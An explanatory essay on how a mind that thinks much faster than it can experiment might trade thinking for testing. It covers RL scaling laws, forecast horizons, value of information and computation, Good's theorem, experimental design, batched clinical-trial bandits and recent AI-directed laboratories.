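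Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured the trade between computation and data. Their agents have no world model. They store their experience and learn from it repeatedly, which is close to what Dyna-Q does with its table. Let u be the number of learning updates per new data point (the paper calls it σ). The data D that an agent needs to reach a given score is then roughly

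D = D_min + (β/u)^α,

where β and α are fitted constants. D_min is the amount of data the agent would need even with unlimited updates. For two standard sets of simulated control tasks, the fitted formulas are

- DeepMind Control: D = D_min × [1 + (u/0.45)^(−0.74)]
- OpenAI Gym: D = D_min × [1 + (u/4.02)^(−0.69)]

They imply these data requirements, as multiples of D_min:

| Updates per data point (u) | DeepMind Control | OpenAI Gym |
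|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 3.61 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 |

In one DeepMind Control task, a simulated cheetah learns to run. The agent needs about 544,000 steps with one update per step and 392,000 with eight. By the paper's formula, the extra updates roughly double the total computation. That is worthwhile if steps are slow or expensive, but even unlimited updates would save only another 42,000 steps, because D_min is about 350,000. The savings are larger in OpenAI Gym, where eight updates per step cut the data needed by 55 per cent and unlimited updates would cut it by 72 per cent.

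Extra updates can also do harm before the agent gets near D_min. An agent that trains too often on the same stored steps overfits, so its predictions fit the old data well but new data badly. Its network can also lose the ability to learn from later experience. Rybkin and colleagues found that smaller batches per update and smaller corrections counteract these problems, and the fitted formulas assume both.

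Part of D_min turned out to depend on the size of the network. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, varied the number of parameters, N, as well as u, and fitted

D = D_min + (a/u)^α + (b/N)^β.

A larger network reduces the data needed, but only down to a minimum. On average, agents that used extra computation only for more updates needed 26 per cent more data than agents with the best mix of updates and network size. A mind with high serial speed gains more time from that speed when it adds updates, which mostly run one after another, than when it enlarges the network, which mostly adds work that can run in parallel.

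The "real" steps in both papers took place in simulators, so physical robots might give different constants. D_min is also extrapolated from a narrow range, mostly one to eight updates, for particular learning algorithms. A better algorithm might need much less data, so D_min isn't the minimum for every possible mind.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Even a perfect model can't forecast a chaotic system for long. In such a system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If the measurement of the starting state is off by δ, the error after time t is about δe^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth. Suppose that the forecast stops being useful once the error reaches Δ. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

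t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting measurements adds 6.6 days to the forecast. Extending the forecast by a month would require measurements about 33,000 times as accurate.

The speed-up factor doesn't appear in this formula. A faster mind finishes the forecast sooner, but it can't forecast further ahead unless it also works out a better starting state from the available measurements. The atmosphere may be even harder to predict than the formula suggests. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. If so, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and no measurement can extend it past a fixed limit.

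The orbits of the inner planets are also chaotic, but errors in them take millions of years to double, so we can still predict eclipses.

Computation is still useful beyond the point where a model can predict individual events. A forecaster can run the model from many slightly different starting states and count how often each outcome occurs. This may give good enough odds of rain next month to decide how many umbrellas to stock, even though it can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon.

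### Errors that build up during a rehearsal

A learned model's rules are also usually slightly wrong. Each predicted step becomes the input to the next prediction, so the mistakes build up. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it gets 100 steps right about 90 per cent of the time. For the 20,000 steps it takes to find a diamond, the chance is about two in a billion. Many mistakes don't matter (a cloud may be in the wrong place), so this calculation exaggerates the danger, but it explains why long rehearsals need much more accurate models than short ones.

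Chaos makes the problem worse by amplifying each new error. Suppose a model adds one unit of error a day. After ten days, the total is ten units if errors only add up, but about 89 if they also double every two days.

Dreamer 4 uses several methods to limit the errors that build up in imagined games. Hafner and colleagues found that a common way of training video models leaves subtle errors that accumulate from frame to frame, and that training the network to predict clean frames directly avoids much of this problem. They also add a little noise to the past frames given to the model, so that it learns to handle flaws in the frames it generates. Imagined games start from recorded situations, and the agent learns to estimate the rewards that would come after the imagined part ends. It can therefore practise part of the search for a diamond without imagining all of it correctly.

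### From simulated robots to real ones

Training a robot in simulation avoids slow practice and broken hardware, but the simulator will get friction, motor delays or how soft parts deform slightly wrong. Training then rewards any behaviour that exploits these errors. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, a robot that learns to rely on that grip will score well in the simulator and fall over in the laboratory.

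One remedy is to vary the simulator. In 2019, OpenAI trained a controller entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, while randomly changing the cube's size, the friction and many other properties. A controller that copes with thousands of simulated worlds has a good chance of coping with the real one. The real hand solved the cube, but it succeeded only about a fifth of the time on the hardest scrambles.

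Engineers can also measure what the simulator gets wrong and correct for it. The same year, researchers at ETH Zurich recorded how the motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, responded to commands. They trained a small neural network on a few minutes of these recordings and added it to their simulator. Controllers trained in this simulator worked on the real robot without further tuning, and the robot ran faster than it had before.

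Walking also tolerates small simulator errors because feedback is fast. The robot senses its position many times a second and corrects its movements, so these errors don't have to build up as they would in a long forecast. Errors are more dangerous when results arrive late, because the agent may go a long way in the wrong direction before it finds out.

### Living cells

Cells are much harder to simulate than eclipses, games or robots, because biologists know only some of the rules and can't measure the full state of a cell. Researchers train virtual cell models on data to predict how gene activity will change when someone adds a drug or turns down a gene.

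The non-profit Arc Institute runs a public competition for these models. In 2025, more than 1,200 teams predicted the effects of turning down particular genes in human embryonic stem cells. According to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost all the models had a larger average error than a simple baseline, though they made significant progress in identifying the affected genes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the scoring didn't penalise teams for doing worse than the baseline on average error, and the best teams concentrated on the other measures. But the winners reported that purely AI-based methods didn't consistently beat statistical baselines, and they added simple statistics to their own model.

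*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including three simple baselines, on conditions outside the training data. The complex models didn't consistently beat the linear baselines. In one test on cells from new donors, all nine models' predictions had a correlation above 0.9 with the measured changes in gene activity, but each model's list of the 50 most affected genes overlapped with the correct list by only about 35 per cent.

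The models did even worse when two genes changed together. The overlap stayed below 20 per cent for every model, even when the training data included other experiments on each gene. For new drugs, two of the models got the direction of the change right about 81 per cent of the time but predicted less than a third of its size. A biologist who wants to know which genes a drug affects, and how strongly, would still have to run the experiment.

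The 2026 competition asked for predictions of how six types of cell would respond to being disturbed, using models that hadn't been trained on data from disturbed cells of those types. In Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), the organisers said they'd be pleasantly surprised if anyone could reliably replace the experiment that year. Illumina, a DNA-sequencing company, won, and credited a new algorithm and its own experimental data from more than 200 cell lines. Its announcement gives no scores, so we can't tell from it how close Illumina came to replacing the experiment.

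More data doesn't always help. Mao and colleagues found that adding one dataset to the training improved the average result on all six measures, while adding another from the same laboratory made all six worse. Still, Biohub (2026), a biology research organisation, says an accurate model of the cell will need orders of magnitude more data than exist today. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) announces $1.8 billion for this effort, apparently including more than $500 million that the US government had already invested. Much of the effort goes into new measurements of real cells.

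This partly supports Kelly's objection that simulations depend on slow experiments, but researchers needn't repeat the experiments for every question. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years. It can predict a new structure in minutes or hours, and is most reliable for proteins similar to those it was trained on. If a virtual cell ever becomes that accurate, a fast mind could use it to answer millions of questions between real experiments.

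## Choosing which experiment to run when deliberation is nearly free

When simulation can't replace experiments, a mind has to choose which ones to run, and a fast mind can think much more before it commits to one. How much it should think, and which experiments are still worth running afterwards, depends on how much the thinking and each experiment would improve the decision.

Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which pays 60 for certain, and option B, which pays 100 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The agent gives B an even chance of working. It can also run a test that reports whether B works. The report is right 80 per cent of the time, whether B works or not. The agent cares only about its average payoff.

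### What a test is worth

Without the test, the agent takes A, which is worth 60, because B is worth only 50 on average. A favourable report raises the chance that B works to 0.8, which makes B worth 80, so the agent switches to it. After an unfavourable report, B is worth 20, and the agent keeps A. The two reports are equally likely, so an agent that tests first can expect (80 + 60)/2 = 70, and the test is worth 10.

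This 10 is the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the agent makes an observation before it. Write P(e) for the probability of result e, and U(a | e) for the expected payoff of act a once the agent knows that result. The value of information is then

Σ P(e) × max U(a | e) − max U(a),

where the sum runs over the possible results and each maximum picks the best act. It doesn't include the price of the test, so the agent should test if the price is below 10. A perfect test would be worth 20, the most that any test could be worth here.

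All of the test's value comes from the favourable report, because only that report changes the choice. B is the better option only if its chance of working is above 0.6. A favourable report multiplies the odds that B works by four, and an unfavourable one divides them by four, so the test can change the choice only if the starting probability is between about 0.27 and 0.86. Outside that range, the agent still learns something from the test but makes the same choice whatever the report.

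### What thinking is worth

Suppose the agent also has old records about B that it hasn't analysed. It expects the analysis to put the probability that B works at either 0.9 or 0.1, and it considers the two equally likely. At 0.9 it would take B, worth 90, and at 0.1 it would take A, worth 60. The average is 75, so the analysis is worth 15.

The value of computation is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the agent thinks more before making it, without new observations. A test brings in a new fact, while analysis only works out what the agent's existing facts imply. An ideal reasoner that saw every implication at once would gain nothing from computation but could still gain from tests. Any other reasoner is uncertain about how a long analysis will turn out, in much the same way as it is about a test. *Information value theory*, which Ronald Howard developed in the 1960s to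 value observations, can therefore be applied to thinking as well, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) draws on it for that purpose.

If the agent does the analysis first, the test loses its value:

| Probability that B works | After a favourable report | After an unfavourable report | Choice | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (before the analysis) | 0.80 | 0.20 | B or A, depending on the report | 10 |
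| 0.9 (after the analysis) | 0.97 | 0.69 | B either way | 0 |
| 0.1 (after the analysis) | 0.31 | 0.03 | A either way | 0 |

If the agent runs the test first, the test is worth 10 and the analysis adds only 5. Both orders lead to an expected payoff of 75, but an agent that starts with the analysis reaches it without running the test. Starting with the test might be sensible for a person who needed months for the analysis, but it would usually be a waste for a mind that could finish the analysis in minutes.

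### Good's theorem

The test in the table is sometimes worthless but never harmful. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that, in general, a free observation never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the result will change the choice. The idea had already appeared in a neglected 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, as Torsell (2024) notes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

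The proof compares two quantities:

- choosing now: max Σ P(e) × U(a | e)
- looking first: Σ P(e) × max U(a | e)

Both averages cover the same possible results. An agent that chooses now has to use one act for all of them, while an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each. The average for looking first therefore can't be lower. In the example it is 70, compared with 60 for choosing now.

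The proof assumes, among other things, that the observation is free and that making it doesn't change the outcomes of the options. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates the second condition with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Pruss (2026) gives a milder case, in which someone starts a car to learn about it before a bet and uses up petrol that the bet depends on.

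Pruss also shows that this condition is hard to state. Each bet must have the same payoff for each possible outcome whether or not the agent makes the observation, but its average payoff can differ. For example, a one-dollar bet that a tossed coin landed heads pays 50 cents on average to someone who hasn't looked and a full dollar to someone who looked and then chose it, even though looking changed neither the coin nor the bet.

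The agent must also expect to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. Someone who expects to misread the result has no such guarantee. Nor does someone who holds only a range of probabilities, such as "between 0.3 and 0.7", as Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?*

Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem fails even for agents who handle evidence perfectly. In one of his four cases, a reader can look up the villain of a crime novel before choosing between it and a biography. The information is free but spoils the novel. A commenter replied that reading a spoiled novel is a different act. On that view, the information changes the reader's options, and the theorem still holds. The other three cases involve someone who has predicted the agent's behaviour or observed such a prediction. Drug trials rarely have either feature,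 so these cases matter more for the foundations of decision theory than for choosing experiments.

Skyrms extends the theorem to pure thought. The agent needn't know what kind of insight is coming, but it must trust its thinking enough that, if it learned now that it would end up with probability 0.9 for B, it would be willing to adopt 0.9 immediately. It follows that the average of the probabilities it might end up with must equal its present one, as in the example, where half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1 is 0.5. Ulysses fails this condition because he expects the sirens to convince him that the rocks are safe, but doesn't think being convinced would be evidence of safety. An agent that tends to talk itself into things is in a similar position, and thinking can harm it even when it is free.

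### When to stop thinking

Good's theorem seems to imply that an agent should think forever if thinking is free. Skyrms describes an agent that can always get more free information and postpone its choice. If it accepts every offer, it never acts and never gets a payoff. The theorem compares choosing now with looking and then choosing, but this agent never chooses. Skyrms concludes that we have to evaluate a whole policy of deliberation, and suggests a time limit with a default choice as one way to make sure deliberation ends.

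Computer scientists call the problem of deciding what to think about, and for how long, metareasoning. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the standard approach in the late 1980s. Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives it as two steps:

1. Keep doing the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost, until none has a positive net value.
2. Take the action that now looks best.

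Russell tested this with a program that played the board game Othello. Before examining a possible future position, the program checked whether any value it could find there would change its choice of move, and skipped the position if not. It played eight games against a standard search method that looked six moves ahead, and examined about a sixtieth as many positions. It won six of the games, though eight are too few to establish which program played better.

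Programs like this usually evaluate each computation as if it were the last before acting. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that this shortcut isn't valid in general, and the same problem arises with tests. An agent with probability 0.9 for B gains nothing from a single test. But if it ran the test twice, with independent errors, two unfavourable reports would lower that probability to 0.36 and it would switch to A. The pair is therefore worth 2.4, and an agent that values only one step at a time would stop too early.

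The immediate benefit of a step of thought is a less reliable guide to its full value when the penalty for thinking is small. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) studied a program that had to answer a yes-or-no question. It could take up to 29 steps of thought, each of which gave it a noisy hint and reduced its reward by a fixed amount. They calculated the exact value of taking another step in each situation and tested which simpler quantities predicted it. When the penalty per step was a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, the benefit of a single step predicted this value perfectly. When the penalty was a thousandth of the reward, the best predictor gave more weight to the value of knowing the answer for certain. In cases where more than one step was worthwhile, a method that combined the two quantities performed about 20 per cent better on average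 than one that considered only the benefit of the next step.

As thinking comes to require almost no time or compute, an agent should care less about what its next thought will achieve and more about where a long line of thought could lead. It still has to choose which lines to pursue, because the number of possible lines grows much faster than any realistic speed-up. Callaway and colleagues note that finding the best sequence of computations exactly is itself intractable.

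### Measuring what a test can teach

The value of information depends on a particular decision, but researchers often want to learn about something without knowing how they'll use the knowledge. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure for such cases in 1956. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts that he used information theory to compare experiments and judged the best to be the one with the most expected information.

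Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

An even chance between two answers has an entropy of one bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it. In statistics, choosing experiments by their expected information gain is called Bayesian experimental design. To use it, an experimenter needs a probability for each hypothesis and a model of the results each hypothesis would lead to.

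The test of option B has an expected gain of 0.28 bits at even odds, and 0.10 bits for an agent that has analysed the records and reached a probability of 0.9. That agent would still learn something from the test, but no result would change its choice between A and B. Expected information gain is a sensible guide for open-ended research, where a result may affect many later decisions. But an agent with only one decision to make could waste days collecting information that has no effect on it.

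### Tests that thinking makes worth running

More thinking can also make a worthless test valuable. Suppose the agent has analysed the records, reached a probability of 0.9 for B and decided against the test. After more thought, it realises that the laboratory may have mixed up its sample labels. If so, the records are no evidence about B, and the probability returns to 0.5. The agent gives a mix-up an even chance, so its overall probability for B falls to 0.7, halfway between 0.9 and 0.5.

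B is now worth 70 without the test. If the agent runs the test, it will choose B after a favourable report and A after an unfavourable one, for an average of 78.8. The test it had just rejected is therefore worth 8.8. The agent has also thought of a new test, checking the labels, which would be worth 5 if it settled the question for certain.

The agent's expected payoff has fallen from 90 to 78.8, even with the test, but the thinking did no harm, because the 90 came from a model that left out a real possibility. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the agent couldn't assign a probability to a discovery it hadn't imagined.

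Cheap thought also makes some complicated experiments worthwhile. Suppose the agent at even odds could run a second experiment with the same price and delay as the simple test. Its measurements would take a human 1,000 hours to interpret, but the interpretation is right 95 per cent of the time. Before the cost of interpretation, this experiment is worth 17.5, against 10 for the simple test. If an hour of thought costs 0.01, interpretation costs 10, which leaves 7.5, so the simple test is better. If thought is a thousand times cheaper, interpretation costs only 0.01, and the complicated experiment is much better. After the agent has analysed the records, the simple test is worth nothing, but the complicated experiment would still be worth 3.9 at a probability of 0.9 and 1.1 at 0.1.

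Engineers already behave differently when trials are expensive. On the If Anyone Builds It page about experiments, Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes. Programmers try things constantly and fix what breaks, because each trial takes almost no time or money. The builders of a probe work for years to get it right, put as many experiments on board as they can, and include general-purpose equipment that they can direct from Earth for experiments they think of later. Scarce trials may not be the only reason for this care, because a failure also destroys an expensive machine. But the comparison supports the view that people put more thought into each trial when trials are scarce.

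When thinking takes very little time or effort, an agent should skip tests whose results it can predict or that couldn't change its choice. It should also be more willing to run experiments that are hard to design and interpret, if it learns more from them per day of waiting. It may end up running more tests or fewer, because thinking settles some questions and raises others.

### The cost of finding the best design

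Working out which experiment is best can take a great deal of computation. To estimate the expected information gain of one design, a program simulates many results and, for each one, averages over many hypotheses to calculate how surprising that result would be. *Multimodal Information Gain in Bayesian Design of Experiments* (2021) finds that the computation needed for this nested calculation grows with the cube of the precision required. A thousand times as much computation therefore makes the estimate only ten times as precise, and the program has to repeat the calculation for every design it compares.

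Better methods have reduced the amount of computation needed. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes some that need computation proportional to the square of the precision, so a thousandfold increase in computation makes the estimate about 32 times as precise. Most of this computation splits into independent samples, so many slow copies of a mind could do it about as well as one fast mind.

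The usual way to plan a series of experiments is to pick whichever experiment is most informative now, update on the result, and repeat. Rainforth and colleagues point out that this ignores how one experiment affects what later ones can reveal. A newer approach, deep adaptive design, trains a neural network in advance on simulated series of experiments. During the real series, the network takes the results so far and picks the next experiment almost instantly. In tests, it also chose better experiments than the step-by-step approach. Training the network still takes a lot of computation, but this happens before the experiments start, when there may be more time.

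None of this is a strong objection to thinking before testing. A mind only has to find a design that improves the experiment enough to justify the search, even if it isn't the best possible design. When computation is plentiful and tests are slow, a modest improvement can justify a long search.

### Hypotheses missing from the model

A more serious problem is that every calculation of this kind takes the list of hypotheses as given. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of a researcher who assumes that a drug's effect rises or falls in a straight line with the dose. Under that assumption, the most informative experiments are always at the lowest and highest doses, because widely separated points give the best estimate of a line's slope. This design is excellent if the assumption is right. But if the drug works only at middle doses, the researcher will see no effect at either end and conclude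 that it doesn't work at any dose.

Further calculation with the same model won't reveal the error. It will only give the same two doses more precisely, and each new result will make the researcher more confident in the wrong line. Rainforth and colleagues report that methods of this kind sometimes get stuck running almost the same experiment repeatedly, a problem they regard as largely unsolved.

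A fast mind has an advantage here if it spends some of its time looking for missing hypotheses, as the agent did when it thought of the mixed-up labels. It can list the ways its model might be wrong and work out what each would look like in the data. But it cannot tell when the list is complete, so it should also run a few experiments that look uninformative under its model, such as a trial at a middle dose. Good's theorem gives no reason to run them, but they may be the only experiments that can show the model is wrong.

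### Deadlines

Thinking that costs almost nothing can still take wall-clock time. Suppose each day of delay reduces the payoff by 4, whichever option the agent chooses. A three-day test then reduces the payoff by 12. Since the test is worth only 10, no agent should run it, however fast it thinks.

The delay from analyzing the records, by contrast, depends on how fast the mind thinks. If the analysis takes 100 hours of human thought, a person working without breaks would need just over four days. That delay would cost about 17, which is more than the 15 that the analysis is worth. A mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast would finish in six minutes, at a delay cost of about 0.02. Avoiding delay is therefore a second reason for a fast mind to prefer thinking to testing, even if its thoughts cost as much money as a person's.

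But a short enough deadline limits any mind. If the offer of option B expires in one minute, the same mind has less than 17 hours' worth of thought, too little to finish the analysis. It has to decide which part of the records to read first, as a person with a few days would. Some of the thinking may also have to wait for the test results, and some choices are worth postponing because they are irreversible.

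## Running many trials at once

A three-day test still takes three days if a hundred others run at the same time. When results are slow, a project's length depends mainly on how many rounds of feedback it needs. Extra tests within a round require more money and materials, but they add little delay and can make later rounds unnecessary.

### More tests, fewer rounds

Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a new glue fails, which could lie in any of 1,000 narrow bands. Each test holds a sample at one temperature for a day and shows whether the glue fails above or below it. A round of k tests at evenly spaced temperatures shows which of k + 1 groups of bands contains the answer. After r rounds the engineer can distinguish (k + 1)^r bands, so (k + 1)^r must be at least 1,000.

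Suppose also that each test takes an hour of human thought to set up and interpret, and that nobody takes breaks:

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time for a human | Time at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10.4 days | 10.0 days |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 4.1 days | 3.0 days |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 4.6 days | 2.0 days |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 42.6 days | 1.0 day |

The human finishes soonest with three rounds, because using fewer would mean larger batches that take too long to think through. The fast mind finishes soonest with one round, but it may still prefer two or three, since going from three rounds to two requires 35 extra tests and going from two to one requires another 937.

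The number of extra tests needed to save rounds depends on the problem. If exactly one of 1,000 drugs kills a bacterium, each failure rules out only one drug. Testing the drugs one at a time takes about 500 rounds on average, with one test per round, while testing all 1,000 at the same time takes one round and only about twice as many tests.

### Trials with patients

In a clinical trial, each test also has a cost to the patient who gets the worse treatment. Suppose doctors have T patients and two treatments, and don't know which is better. They want to find out while giving the better one to as many patients as possible. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. They measure the loss by the regret,

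R = Tμ* − Σ μₜ,

where μ* is the average benefit of the better treatment, μₜ is the average benefit of the treatment that patient t gets, and the sum runs over all patients. If one treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and the other 50 per cent, giving the worse one to 1,000 people produces a regret of 100 cures.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, studied the case where results arrive only after a whole batch of patients. Their method is simple:

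1. Give each treatment to half of the batch.
2. When the results arrive, check whether one treatment is clearly better. If so, use it for everyone from then on.
3. Otherwise, repeat with a larger batch.
4. If there is still no clear winner before the last batch, give everyone in it the treatment that has done better so far.

Doctors who saw every result before treating the next patient could keep the regret to roughly √T, even if the difference between the treatments had the most awkward size possible. With M batches, the worst-case regret is roughly T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). For a million patients, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, this gives:

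| Batches | Exponent | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| one per patient | 1/2 | 1,000 |

A few batches are enough because their sizes grow quickly. If the doctors have treated t patients and still see no clear winner, the treatments probably differ by no more than about 1/√t. Giving a patient the worse treatment then does little harm, so the next batch can be much larger. To keep the regret from each batch below some amount a, the next batch can run until patient number a√t. With three batches and a million patients, a is about 2,700. The first batch ends at patient 2,700, the second at about patient 139,000, and the third covers everyone else. Five equal batches would do much worse, because half of the 200,000 people in the first batch would get the inferior treatment even if the difference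 was large.

Each extra batch roughly halves the gap between the exponent and 1/2. Because the exponent multiplies the logarithm of T, the gap stops mattering once 2^M is about as large as log T. So about log₂(log T) batches are enough, or about four for a million patients and five for a trillion.

Perchet and colleagues apply their method to a study that checked patients for sexually transmitted infections six months after treatment. Their method would take a year and a half, while UCB2, a standard method, could need 56 batches, or 28 years. In simulations with 10,000 to 40,000 patients and bell-shaped outcomes, five batches gave less regret than UCB2 did with about 50. UCB2 usually did better in the other simulations, so using few batches can increase regret.

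Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of treatments by dropping the clearly worse ones after each batch. They also proved that using earlier results to choose batch sizes hardly helps. In their simulations with three options and 50,000 trials, four batches did almost as well as full feedback. Small numbers of batches compare less well with full feedback on easier problems than in the worst case, though. If the best option beats the others by a clear margin, full feedback can reduce the regret to roughly log T, and matching that takes about log T batches, or 14 for a million patients.

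These theorems are encouraging for a mind with slow feedback, but they assume a fixed list of options. In research, the most useful result of a round of trials may be an idea for an option that wasn't on the list.

### Several questions in one trial

A laboratory with room for only a few tests can still answer many questions in one round if each test bears on several of them. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends such experiments for fast minds, and statisticians have used them for about a century.

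A factorial design changes several things at once. Suppose a chemist wants to know how heat, salt and stirring affect a reaction, and runs all eight combinations of a high and a low setting for each. The chemist can estimate the effect of heat by comparing the four hot runs with the four cold ones, and then use the same eight runs to estimate the effects of salt and stirring. Changing one thing at a time would take 16 runs for the same precision, four at the starting settings and four for each change. It would also miss interactions, such as salt helping only when the mixture is hot.

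The number of combinations doubles with each new factor, so testing every combination of ten factors takes 1,024 runs. Chemists can run a well-chosen fraction of them instead. Eight runs are enough to estimate the separate effects of seven factors if the factors don't interact. If they do, the effect of heat and salt together may be indistinguishable from the effect of some third factor, because the design gives both the same pattern in the data. The chemist then has to rely on prior knowledge about which explanation is likelier, or run another round.

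A pooled design tests mixtures of samples. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus. A laboratory can number the samples from 0 to 999 in binary, using ten digits for each, and prepare ten pools. The first pool contains a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Reading each positive result as 1 and each negative result as 0 gives the infected sample's number. All ten tests can run in a single round, whereas the ten tests used to find the glue's failure temperature took ten rounds.

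The method is fragile in this simple form. If samples 1 and 2 are both infected, the positive pools give the number 3, and a single false result also leads to the wrong sample. Extra pools can guard against both problems, but they make it harder to calculate which samples are infected. This is usually a good trade for a mind that can think much faster than it can run tests.

### Laboratories directed by AI

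The largest recent example is a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected the language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells without living cells. GPT-5 designed plates that each tested 78 mixtures four times, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

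Six rounds over six months each tested between about 1,700 and 7,800 mixtures. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, against $698 for the previous record, and yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. The mixtures usually incubated for 20 hours, less than a twentieth of a round. Preparing materials, handling dozens of plates and retesting the best mixtures probably took up much of the rest, so better laboratory organisation might shorten a round far more than a faster model would.

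People did much of this work. They wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the chemicals, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for, and retested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes. The record figures come from those retests. After the third round, people also improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the gains still need to be shown for other proteins.

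*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a much smaller study, directly compares a language model's choices with those of Bayesian optimisation, a standard algorithm that picks each test using a statistical model of the results so far. A robot mixed dyes one at a time to match a target colour, and the language model needed fewer attempts. If that holds for harder problems, better thinking could save rounds as well as tests, but the study had only six runs.

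In October 2026, Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one let an AI choose its own research question. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's system Maria proposed a way to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* reports that Maria planned the first 384 experiments in 30 minutes. After chemists had adjusted the plan, the robots started two days later, and Maria finished analysing the results six days after that.

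The first round almost failed. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients used in nearly all 384 experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the AI had predicted. Because so many experiments shared this flaw, they revealed little more about it than a single test would have. But the round was large enough to include an experiment without that pair, and it worked. After the system replaced the ingredients, 37 of 96 experiments succeeded, and then six of a final seven.

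An agent can guard against a flaw shared by all the trials by running a small pilot first. The pilot takes a whole round if the flaw shows up only in the final result, but much less time if an early measurement reveals it. Small steps make such flaws easier to catch. In one series of experiments in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an AI system noticed partway through that a measurement had failed, and corrected it.

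Two other projects used very different numbers of rounds. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes 10,080 reactions in two rounds, which raised the average yield of a reaction used in drug research from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent. XYZ.pl's *Polski startup chwali się przełomem w wykorzystaniu AI w nauce* quotes Molecule.one as saying this took three months. By contrast, PoLARIS, an automated laboratory that makes light-emitting crystals, ran 120 experiments one after another in 12 hours, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*.

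| Laboratory | Rounds | Tests | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoLARIS | 120 | 120 | 12 hours |
| Gemini and Maria | 3 | 487 | 1 month |
| GPT-5.4 and Maria | 2 | 10,080 | 3 months |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | 6 | about 29,500 | 6 months |

PoLARIS gets a result every six minutes, so it loses little by waiting for each one before choosing the next test. The other laboratories would have needed years to run their tests one at a time.

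### When larger rounds stop helping

Equipment limits the size of a round. Molecule.one (2025) reported running 12,000 reactions a week. At that rate, a round of a million would take 83 weeks, and the first results would arrive long before the last tests began. It would make sense to use them in choosing the later tests, so in practice the million tests would become many smaller rounds.

Materials can run out or be unavailable. GPT-5 suggested several enzymes that might have made the protein cheaper, but Ginkgo couldn't buy most of them and left them out. Cheaper thought doesn't reduce the cost of materials either. Smith and colleagues say that chemicals and disposable supplies, rather than staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory.

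Some tests also depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a project needs three tests in sequence, each with ten possible results, and each result calls for a different next test. Finishing in a single round would mean running every test that might be needed, which is 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 tests instead of three. Even that is impossible if the second test uses something the first one makes, such as a new cell line that has to grow before a drug can be tested on it.

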